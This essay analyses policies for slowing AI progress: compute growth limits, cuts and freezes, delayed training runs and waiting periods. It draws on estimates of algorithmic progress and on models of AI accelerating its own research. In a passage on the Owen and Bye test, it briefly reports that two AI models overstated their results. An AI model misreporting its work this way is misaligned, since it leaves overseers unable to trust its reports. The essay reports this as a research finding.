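Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed a worldwide limit on growth in the size of AI training runs of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050, which is 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Nardo modeled it on the 2°C target for global warming, a single number that people can support for different reasons and pursue with different policies. Training compute was then growing about 0.5 OOMs a year. Nardo calculated that a 100,000-fold increase would take 25 years under the limit instead of 10.

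Capabilities would slow down far less than that. Epoch AI summarizes the growth of training compute as four- to fivefold a year. If it would otherwise grow 4.5-fold, the limit has these effects:

| Algorithms improve | Growth without the limit (OOMs a year) | Growth with the limit | Remaining time multiplied by | Threshold 20 months away moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 65 months |
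| Threefold a year | 1.13 | 0.68 | 1.7 | 33 months |
| Sixfold a year | 1.43 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 29 months |

The limit cuts the growth rate of compute by more than two thirds, but it adds only 9 to 13 months before the threshold is reached if the threshold would otherwise be 20 months away.

Nardo's version would also have started with a large cut in the level of compute. It allowed 10^24 operations in 2022 and grew from there. Nardo fixed the starting point in the past so that nobody could get a looser limit by delaying negotiations. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had used an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 operations, about 16 times the limit at that date. A model that size would have had to wait until March 2029, so Nardo called the target an effective moratorium on anything larger than GPT-4 until then.

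However, a moratorium on using as much compute as GPT-4 did would still let companies match its capabilities with more efficient algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a company could have matched GPT-4 within the limit by the end of 2024. With sixfold yearly gains, it could have done so by the middle of that year.

Nardo partly anticipated this by proposing to measure each model by its "effective training footprint", which counts a major algorithmic innovation as if it were extra compute. If the footprint captured all algorithmic progress, effective compute itself would grow only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and the remaining time would be more than five times as long. But regulators would then have to know how efficient each company's secret methods are, and many small improvements might never count as major. Commenters suggested adjusting the compute limit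 with a basket of AI benchmarks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. One of them pointed out that developers could move into kinds of task the basket doesn't cover.

### How fast algorithms improve

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale of capability and compares their scores with the compute used to train them. Epoch AI uses this comparison to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. The compute data is the weak point because companies usually keep it secret. If outsiders overestimate a model's training compute, they underestimate how much its algorithms contributed.

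Anthropic's training compute seems to have grown more slowly while its algorithms kept improving. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That is at most 3.6 times the estimate for GPT-4, which was released three years earlier. If compute had grown 4.5-fold a year, it would have reached about 90 times that estimate.

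This is strong evidence that a company can reach the frontier without rapidly scaling up its training runs, but it doesn't give a rate of algorithmic progress. "Most" also allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. The figure covers both stages of training, but not the experiments that led to the better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

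Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress in a direct experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

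The largest runs in these experiments used only 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and the experiments left out reinforcement learning and anything companies keep secret. The true rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier is therefore probably higher. The role of data also matters for policy, because a limit on training compute does little to stop companies from collecting and filtering better text.

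Some past gains came from fixing mistakes, which can only be done once. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions that developers balanced model size and training data badly until 2022, when a new rule fixed the mistake.

Much higher estimates, up to about 60-fold a year, measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls after its release. They depend partly on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many researchers think used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Other developers can easily match such models with less compute. This catch-up rate matters for how soon smaller companies can copy a dangerous capability, but it overstates how fast the leading companies are improving.

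The choice of estimate determines how much time anyone could gain by stopping the growth of training compute while algorithms carry on as before. If compute otherwise grows 4.5-fold a year:

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress | Remaining time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's assumption | 1.3-fold a year | 6.7 |
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI's figure in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* | 3-fold | 2.4 |
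| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.8 |

*My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress. If so, stopping all other sources of progress would multiply the remaining time by only 1.25 to 1.7.

### The acceleration in pretraining

All of these estimates could be out of date if progress sped up in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Lower loss is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

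According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to that range would take about three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

Loss alone cannot show whether better algorithms or more compute caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, along with compute it had not been able to use. If so, part of the steep decline in loss is a one-time catch-up.

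Loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 with GPT-4. At the old rate, a drop that large would take more than three and a half years, so loss must have been nearly flat for much of the time after GPT-4. Comparing 2026 with those years makes the acceleration look larger than comparing it with the long-run trend would. But less than a year of data from one company is not enough to tell how much of the new pace will last.

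Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning. The opposite happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but two indexes of general capability did not. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore does not mean that effective compute or capabilities are growing seven times as fast.

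### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Algorithms might not keep improving as fast if compute stopped growing. Progress could slow because researchers would have less compute for experiments than they otherwise would, or because some improvements only help in large training runs.

Nardo's target applies to individual training runs, so a company could keep buying chips and use them for experiments, which might even speed up its algorithmic progress. A limit on all research compute would slow both the growth of training runs and algorithmic progress.

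*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that, like the Transformer, save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. A company that could not increase the size of its training runs would never get most of those savings, even though they appear in the historical record as algorithmic progress.

Davidson thinks this distorts companies' own measurements only slightly. The companies probably compare each new method with one that is a few months old, at nearly the same scale, so little of the measured gain comes from growing compute. Comparisons over many years are more vulnerable to this distortion. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

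There is some evidence that research can speed up without a matching increase in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute for experiments. This is evidence against some economists' prediction that such a shortage would prevent any large speedup. A shortage could still occur later, when AI does even more of the work and each researcher, human or AI, has less compute to test ideas with.

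### A tenfold cut in research compute

If improving algorithms does require compute, a one-time cut in a company's research compute also slows its rate of progress. A 2026 analysis used the AI Futures Model, a computer model of how AI automates AI research, to estimate that progress would be about six times slower with a tenth of the compute for experiments, AI researchers and training (80% interval 3.5 to 8).

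The analysis treats AI development as one long training run. If M is the effective compute that has gone into a company's best model, R is the number of operations it spends on training each year, and A is the efficiency of its algorithms, then

dM/dt = R × A,

and the growth rate of M is R × A / M. Cutting R to a tenth immediately cuts this growth rate to a tenth. It then partly recovers, because the algorithms keep improving while M hardly grows. Eventually M grows as fast as A.

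But A now grows more slowly than before, because the company runs fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers. Suppose the cut reduces the research effort by a factor f. As in the equation for algorithmic progress in the previous section, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Comparing the two companies when their models are equally capable gives the slowdown N:

N = f^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β)).

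N lies between f and 10. It is close to f when ideas barely get harder to find, which means β is near zero, and it approaches 10 when they get harder very quickly. For example, if β is 1 and research effort falls 3.6-fold, N is the square root of 36, which is 6.

The slowdown is larger than the loss of research effort because the company with less compute needs better algorithms to reach the same capability. When N is 6, its algorithms must be about 1.7 times as efficient as the other company's were at that capability, so it has already used up more of the easy ideas.

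Two simpler models give misleading answers. Both multiply all the compute a company has ever spent on training by the efficiency of its latest algorithms. One represents the cut by dividing that total by ten, which makes the company's best AI much worse overnight. This exaggerates the slowdown, because the company would actually keep that AI and could continue training it and use it for research.

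The other way to model the slowdown is to keep the total compute and let it grow at a tenth of the old speed. Progress then slows only by about half or less, because every new algorithm multiplies all past compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute doubles even if the company trains nothing. This method understates the slowdown, since a company has to use new compute to benefit from a new algorithm, and it has only a tenth as much.

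The slowdown may be slightly larger than the AI Futures analysis estimates. Companies sometimes have to start a model from scratch, for example to change its basic design, and that takes far longer with a tenth of the compute. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The next most important number, the effect of experiment compute on that improvement, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

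The factor of six compares a company whose compute falls tenfold and then stays there with one whose compute stops growing but doesn't fall. If two milestones are a year apart for the second company, they are six years apart for the first. They would be less than a year apart for a company whose compute kept growing.

This explains why the result differs so much from the earlier formula for a level cut, in which the delay doesn't depend on how far away the threshold is. That formula assumes growth returns to its old rate. If the company resumed buying chips as fast as before, its algorithms would gradually return to their old rate of improvement too. In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, the delay would then approach the time it takes research compute to grow tenfold. The cut acts like a permanent rate cut only if compute stays down.

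### Smaller cuts and frozen growth

For less drastic measures, one estimate from a discussion of export controls on AI chips is that a fivefold cut in compute would roughly halve the rate of algorithmic progress if humans do the research. This assumes that progress is proportional to the square root of compute, and the square root of 5 is about 2.2. If AI does all the research, the cut would also reduce the number of AI researchers, making progress about 3.5 times slower.

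These numbers leave out the direct effect on training. If we put them into the formula above, with 5 in place of 10 and β equal to 1, overall progress slows about 3.3-fold with human researchers and 4.2-fold with AI researchers.

Freezing compute at its current level is milder than cutting it, but can still have a large effect if it starts early. A simple guess is that half of AI progress comes directly from compute growth and the other half from better algorithms, and that half of the algorithmic progress also depends on compute growth. Stopping that growth would then leave AI progress at a quarter of its old rate. A more detailed calculation, a run of the AI Futures Model, gave the same result. In that run, freezing compute for experiments and training at the start of 2027 delayed an AI that can do all of a company's programming from 2030 to 2039, which made the wait from the start of the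 freeze about four times as long.

Starting the same freeze in 2029 delayed that AI by only about a year, to March 2031. The delay is short because algorithmic progress slows only gradually once compute stops growing. In the model, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from more experiment compute and most of the rest from hiring.

| Measure | What slows down | How many times slower |
|---|---|---|
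| Fivefold cut, human researchers | Algorithmic progress | About 2 |
| Fivefold cut, AI researchers | Algorithmic progress | About 3.5 |
| Tenfold cut, compared with a freeze | All AI progress | About 6 |
| Freeze from 2027 | Progress to fully automated programming | About 4 |
| Freeze from 2029 | Progress to fully automated programming | Under 2 |

The estimates for the freeze depend heavily on the assumption that AI would otherwise automate programming in 2030. Given the rapid progress in 2026, that may happen sooner. If the threshold is only a year or so away, a freeze in 2027 would have about as little effect as the model predicts for a freeze in 2029.

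However, a late freeze would still slow later progress. In the same run, it lengthened the time from fully automated programming to superintelligence, an AI far better than any human, from 1.3 years to four. The freeze from 2027 lengthened it to well over five years.

### Fixed limits allow more capable models each year

Algorithmic progress weakens any limit set at a fixed number of operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company that trains within the limit can use 27 times as much effective compute after three years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it can use 216 times as much. To keep the permitted capability constant, lawmakers would have to divide the limit by three every year in the first case and by six in the second.

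Even a limit that grows slowly could fail to restrain the leading developers. If governments had started the limit at GPT-4's actual compute and raised it by Nardo's 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, it would have reached 1.1 × 10^26 operations by March 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year would have been legal, including some that advanced the frontier.

Existing laws mostly use compute thresholds to decide which models need oversight, and do not forbid models above them. As compute grows, these thresholds cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and two were above 10^26, and it warns that governments may not be prepared for the increase. But as algorithms improve, dangerous models can stay below the thresholds.

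Anthropic supported a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point in a California law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the higher threshold could miss some highly capable models, and that rules should also be based on what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks its training is more efficient. The tenfold reduction offsets about two years of better algorithms if they improve threefold a year, or 15 months if they improve sixfold.

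International agreements face a similar problem, because inspectors can find large data centers more easily than small ones. backslashN argues that Anthropic's figures weaken the case for plans that rely on monitoring compute. One such plan would let researchers publish their algorithms, assuming that only monitored data centers could make dangerous use of them. But about 30,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed can perform 10^26 operations in roughly three months, and Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. An agreement might therefore have to cover much smaller sites than its designers expected, and the minimum size would keep falling as algorithms improved.

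A limit based on pretraining loss avoids part of this problem, since loss falls whether a company uses more compute or better pretraining methods. For this reason, a METR employee in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) calls pretraining loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. But companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. Lorica adds that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models, and would then be ready to move quickly when the limit rose.

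## Slowing AI progress that speeds itself up

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. A better model writes and tests code faster, so researchers find improvements sooner, and the next model helps them even more. If this feedback is strong enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Growth is then superexponential, and some of the formulas for exponential growth no longer hold.

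### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, grouped them into 378 detailed categories, and had Claude study how the company does each kind of work. A separate Claude model then rated AI's role on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a task if it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people only supervise. By this measure, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy.

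Claude was therefore grading itself. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean causing a quarter of the progress, because people may still make the decisions that matter most. Anthropic expects the figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down together.

At OpenAI, agents in the research organization did less total work than people until June 2026. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Very little of their output was high-level planning. When they succeeded at a task that would take a person four to eight hours, a person had usually intervened at least once.

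EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 35% of these four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the share rose from 23% to 46%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

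AI is much worse at coming up with new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both also overstated their results. The test covers only one invention, but it is consistent with OpenAI's observation that agents carry out a lot of research but decide little of it.

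The best evidence of how much AI speeds up its own progress is METR's redacted November study, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

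The doubling warrants caution because it applies to well-specified tasks, and the speed-up falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

If METR is right, halving Anthropic's speed would only return the company to its pace of 2024 and 2025.

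### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Suppose the next doubling takes a time d, and each one after that takes a fraction f less time than the one before. The doublings then take d, d(1 − f), d(1 − f)² and so on, and N of them take

T = d × (1 − (1 − f)^N) / f.

If the first doubling takes d = 4 months, each later doubling takes f = 10% less time than the one before, and the threshold is ten doublings away, the trend reaches it in T = 26 months. The tenth doubling takes only about a month and a half. If every doubling took four months, reaching the threshold would take 40 months.

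Halving the speed throughout makes every doubling take twice as long, which adds 26 months. Halving it for only the first five doublings adds 16.4 months, because they would otherwise have taken that long. Halving it for only the last five adds 9.7 months.

| Measure | Delay if every doubling takes 4 months | Delay if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Half speed throughout | 40 months | 26 months |
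| Half speed for the first five doublings | 20 | 16.4 |
| Half speed for the last five doublings | 20 | 9.7 |
| Level halved today | 4 | 4.4 |
| Level halved after nine doublings | 4 | 1.7 |
| Pause of six months | 6 | 6 |

Slowing the first five doublings to half speed gains 16.4 months, and slowing the last five gains 9.7. The early slowdown gains more only because it lasts longer, 33 months rather than 19. Each month at half speed gains half a month in either case. Someone who wants to study highly capable AI before it becomes dangerous might still prefer the smaller gain at the end.

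A level cut delays the threshold more if it comes earlier, whereas with an ordinary exponential its timing doesn't matter. Halving the level means the trend has to repeat one doubling, and later doublings take less time.

Errors in the threshold matter less when growth accelerates. If the threshold in this example is ten times as high as people thought, the trend reaches it about four months later, rather than 13 months later at a constant speed.

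The formula can't hold forever, because even infinitely many doublings would take only d/f in total. In the example, the quantity would become infinite by month 40, so real feedback has to weaken before then.

Nobody knows f for AI, and past data don't show whether it is above zero. Epoch AI found that two separate trends fit best overall, but that several steadily steepening curves also fit individual measures well. If the growth rate rose once and will now stay constant, the threshold in the example is 40 months away instead of 26. The acceleration in pretraining in 2026 could also be either feedback or a one-time catch-up.

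### Slowing every level by the same proportion

The result for halving the speed throughout doesn't depend on the 10%, or even on growth being superexponential. Let n be the number of doublings the trend has completed, and v(n) its speed at that point, in doublings per month. Each small step dn takes a time of dn/v(n), so the time to the threshold is

T = ∫ dn / v(n), from n = 0 to n = N.

Suppose a policy cuts the speed of progress to a fraction s of its original value at every level. Each step then takes 1/s times as long, so the total time to reach the threshold rises from T to T/s. The delay is T(1 − s)/s, the same as for an ordinary exponential. This holds even if the trend accelerates, fades or jumps along the way.

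The slowed trend follows the same path as the original, only more slowly. At half speed, whatever would have happened by month 10 happens by month 20. The formulas for pauses and temporary slowdowns therefore still apply.

Acceleration shortens T, though, so any percentage cut in speed produces a shorter delay. Gaining the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would require cutting the speed in the example by 32% to 48% at every level. Without the acceleration, a cut of 23% to 38% would be enough.

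### Acceleration that doesn't wait, and feedback that weakens

The 1/s rule holds only if the trend's speed depends solely on how far the trend has got. Some things that speed up AI research depend on the date instead. For example, companies have already ordered many of the chips they will receive over the next year, and those chips will arrive even if AI progress slows down.

Suppose the trend in the example accelerates exactly as before, but entirely because of such outside causes. Halving its speed then delays the threshold by only nine months instead of 26, because the outside causes keep growing while the trend lags behind. A six-month pause is also less effective. If it starts today, the delay is about two months, because research resumes at the higher speed it would have reached without the pause. If it starts in month 20, the delay is about four months.

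The speed of AI progress probably depends on both the level AI has reached and the passage of time. METR's guess that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that the level matters a lot. But compute for experiments and for running agents also grows over time, and more compute makes any given model more useful for research.

The rule can also underestimate a delay, because a slowdown may weaken the feedback. A company with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers, so a better model helps it less. If a policy halves the speed today and also reduces f from 10% to 5%, the threshold moves from 26 months away to 64, a delay of 38 months. A policy that left today's speed unchanged but stopped AI from accelerating research further would delay the threshold by 14 months.

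Weakening the feedback isn't easy, however, because researchers look for ways around restrictions. In August, OpenAI required stronger security for work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute allocated to models of Astra's class in one kind of training fell by 59%. Other models' share of the same work grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop, so the restriction freed very little compute from research as a whole. OpenAI thinks the offset occurred partly because researchers found other uses for the compute.

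### How the AI Futures Model treats feedback

The AI Futures Model, which produced the previous section's estimates for compute cuts and freezes, divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains how AI speeds up research in each stage.

The first stage ends when AI can do all of a company's coding. The model starts from METR's trend in time horizons, then slows it when compute or hiring grows more slowly and speeds it up as AI helps with research. The trend can also be superexponential for a separate reason, since an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches.

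In the second stage, AI becomes skilled at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, which the model's creators call research taste. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company still needs chips to run them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The stage ends when an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs people for AI research.

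AI then improves itself. Whether it does so faster and faster depends mainly on how much more research effort each further improvement requires and how quickly that effort improves AI's taste. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. The acceleration fades if ideas get harder to find too quickly, and the company then needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

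Both outcomes are common in the model's simulations. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its creators, superintelligence follows fully automated coding within a year in 26% of cases and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out that AI could also speed up chip design and production.

Progress can be fast for a while even when the acceleration fades. In one run where AI narrowly failed to sustain the acceleration, AI research made a little over two years' worth of progress in the first year after AI took it over completely.

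These forecasts are sensitive to how the model represents feedback. The December 2025 model predicts fully automated coding three to five years later than the team's previous model did. Most of the change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up research, not from new data about AI.

### How the Forethought model treats feedback

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start later, when AI can already replace every researcher at an AI company. Davidson works at Forethought, a research organization. Their model holds compute constant and asks how fast AI can improve its own software, meaning algorithms, data and everything else that makes AI better without more chips. It uses the same kind of equation as the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues:

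dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × (C^(1−α) × L^α)^λ.

S is the level of software and C is the compute for experiments. As before, L is research labor, α is its share and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ is lower when researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. But AI now does all the labor, so L is proportional to S. Better software means more and better researchers, who improve the software further.

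With C constant, each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. This is the factor 1 − f from the earlier formula. Davidson and Houlden summarize it with a single number,

r = λα/β.

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The estimates are that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating at first.

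It also matters how much faster software progress becomes as soon as AI takes over the research, and how much room for improvement is left. Davidson and Houlden put the new pace at between 2 and 32 times that of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They guess that software can become a million to ten quadrillion times as efficient (6 to 16 orders of magnitude) before it reaches its limits, and they let r fall gradually to zero along the way.

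Recent AI progress has increased effective compute about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, is worth three years. The table shows how long that would take with an eightfold initial speed-up. It sets λα at 0.3 and ignores the limits on software:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for three years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 53 months |
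| 0.8 | 5% longer | 12 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 8 months |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 5 months |

Over ten doublings, it hardly matters whether r is a little above or below 1, and the initial speed-up is more important. With r at 1.2, the ten doublings take 31 months if research becomes twice as fast and two months if it becomes 32 times as fast. Over longer stretches, r matters much more. Ten years' worth of progress would take a year and a half with r at 1.2, but six and a half years with r at 0.8.

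Taking all three uncertainties together, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years' progress in less than a year, and a 20% chance that it makes more than ten years' progress in that time. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers, especially the distance to the limits.

In this model, a lasting cut in compute follows the 1/s rule, because the speed of progress otherwise depends only on the level of software. If λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, a tenfold cut in experiment compute halves the speed at every software level, so the remaining time doubles. If the company also has only a tenth as many AI researchers, the remaining time quadruples instead. The AI Futures analysis of a tenfold cut, which also counted slower training, found a sixfold slowdown.

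The equation also shows when slowing the growth of compute would be enough to restrain AI. If compute keeps growing and r is below 1, software eventually grows at a steady rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. The feedback multiplies software's growth rate by 1/(1 − r), which is 5 if r is 0.8, but halving the growth of compute would still eventually halve the growth of software. If r is above 1, software accelerates even when compute doesn't grow, until it nears its limits.

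### Does compute limit the speed-up?

Suppose a research project spends 30% of its time waiting for experiments. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would run 3.3 times as fast, and better AI could not speed it up further without changing the experiments.

Davidson and Houlden's equation has no such ceiling. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much labor always counts as ten times as much research effort, even with the same number of chips. They acknowledge that this assumption is important. If labor can't replace experiments so easily, the feedback fades sooner than their model predicts.

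Estimates of how much faster people would have to work to double the pace of AI progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and puts the AI Futures Model's figure at around eight. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed from its Mythos model, or about 40 times.

METR's findings fit the lower figures better. If AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old rate, its staff would have to work about three times as fast by Redwood Research's guess, five times by the AI Futures Model and 15 times by Anthropic's own estimate. A 15-fold gain is hard to reconcile with how often people at OpenAI still have to help agents with longer tasks.

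The amount of code Anthropic writes doesn't settle the matter. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this increase must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and AI may just write longer code.

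OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and thinks compute may become more important as other obstacles disappear. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company also had far more compute than in 2025, so this doesn't show how many experiments they could have run with AI's help alone.

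The way AI learns may be another bottleneck. Current models acquire most of their deeper skills during training, not while they work. An automated researcher could think hundreds of times faster than a person and still not properly learn from its discoveries until the next model was trained. AI could then do all AI research without speeding it up very much, at least until someone found a way for models to learn faster.

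But AI can get more out of the same chips. AI with better research taste wastes fewer experiments, and it can write more efficient code for running them. Lifland adds that companies with almost unlimited research labor could turn to lines of research that need less compute.

A limit set by compute could also be high. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI builds its own successors and only compute limits the pace. In that case, restricting chips would be one of the few ways left to slow AI down.

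Even if compute eventually limits the feedback, it may not do so soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A later compute shortage would not delay thresholds that AI reaches within that year.

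## How much delay particular slowdown measures are projected to buy

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI Futures Model, estimates that each of several slowdown measures would cause a delay of between a few days and about a year. The group stresses that these estimates are rough, and an error in its model could affect all of them.

The estimates also assume very fast progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will probably be able to take over AI research completely during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. This means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's November report on Anthropic, even the forecaster with the shortest timelines gave AI only a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029.

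ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much such dates depend on a single assumption. In a model derived from the group's, AI can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. If AI learns to judge the real value of research results only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. That is a difference of 20 months, more than any of the measures below would gain.

### Delaying one training run

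In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No security incident prompted the decision.

Lifland projects that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Stopping all progress for six weeks would have gained 42 days, so gaining two or three days is equivalent to slowing all progress by 5 to 7% for six weeks. If dangerous capabilities are a year away, permanently slowing progress by less than 1% would gain as much.

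The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continued. Researchers could still run experiments, improve existing models and use them as agents, then apply what they learned to the postponed run. If algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year, a run that starts six weeks late can use methods that are 13 to 23% more efficient, so it produces a better model than it would have on schedule.

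Amodei called the six-week delay to Anthropic's getting this particular model "very substantial" because the leading American companies in the race are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate of two to three days, which is for how much later AI becomes dangerous.

Anthropic has said it would postpone the run further if necessary. If progress stayed 5 to 7% slower, a six-month delay would gain only 9 to 13 days. But the slowdown would probably grow over time as researchers ran out of ways to improve their older models.

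### Waiting before a new model may help with research

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a speed limit that would keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement. He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

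A waiting period makes research labor less productive, because people and AI agents have to work with older models. It doesn't reduce the compute for experiments or training. Tadepalli uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If using older models makes the total labor 10% less effective, software progress slows by about 6%.

Lifland's projections are medians with high uncertainty. A 60 to 90 day wait starting in January 2027 would postpone full automation of AI research by about 2 months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait that companies kept up throughout would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks.

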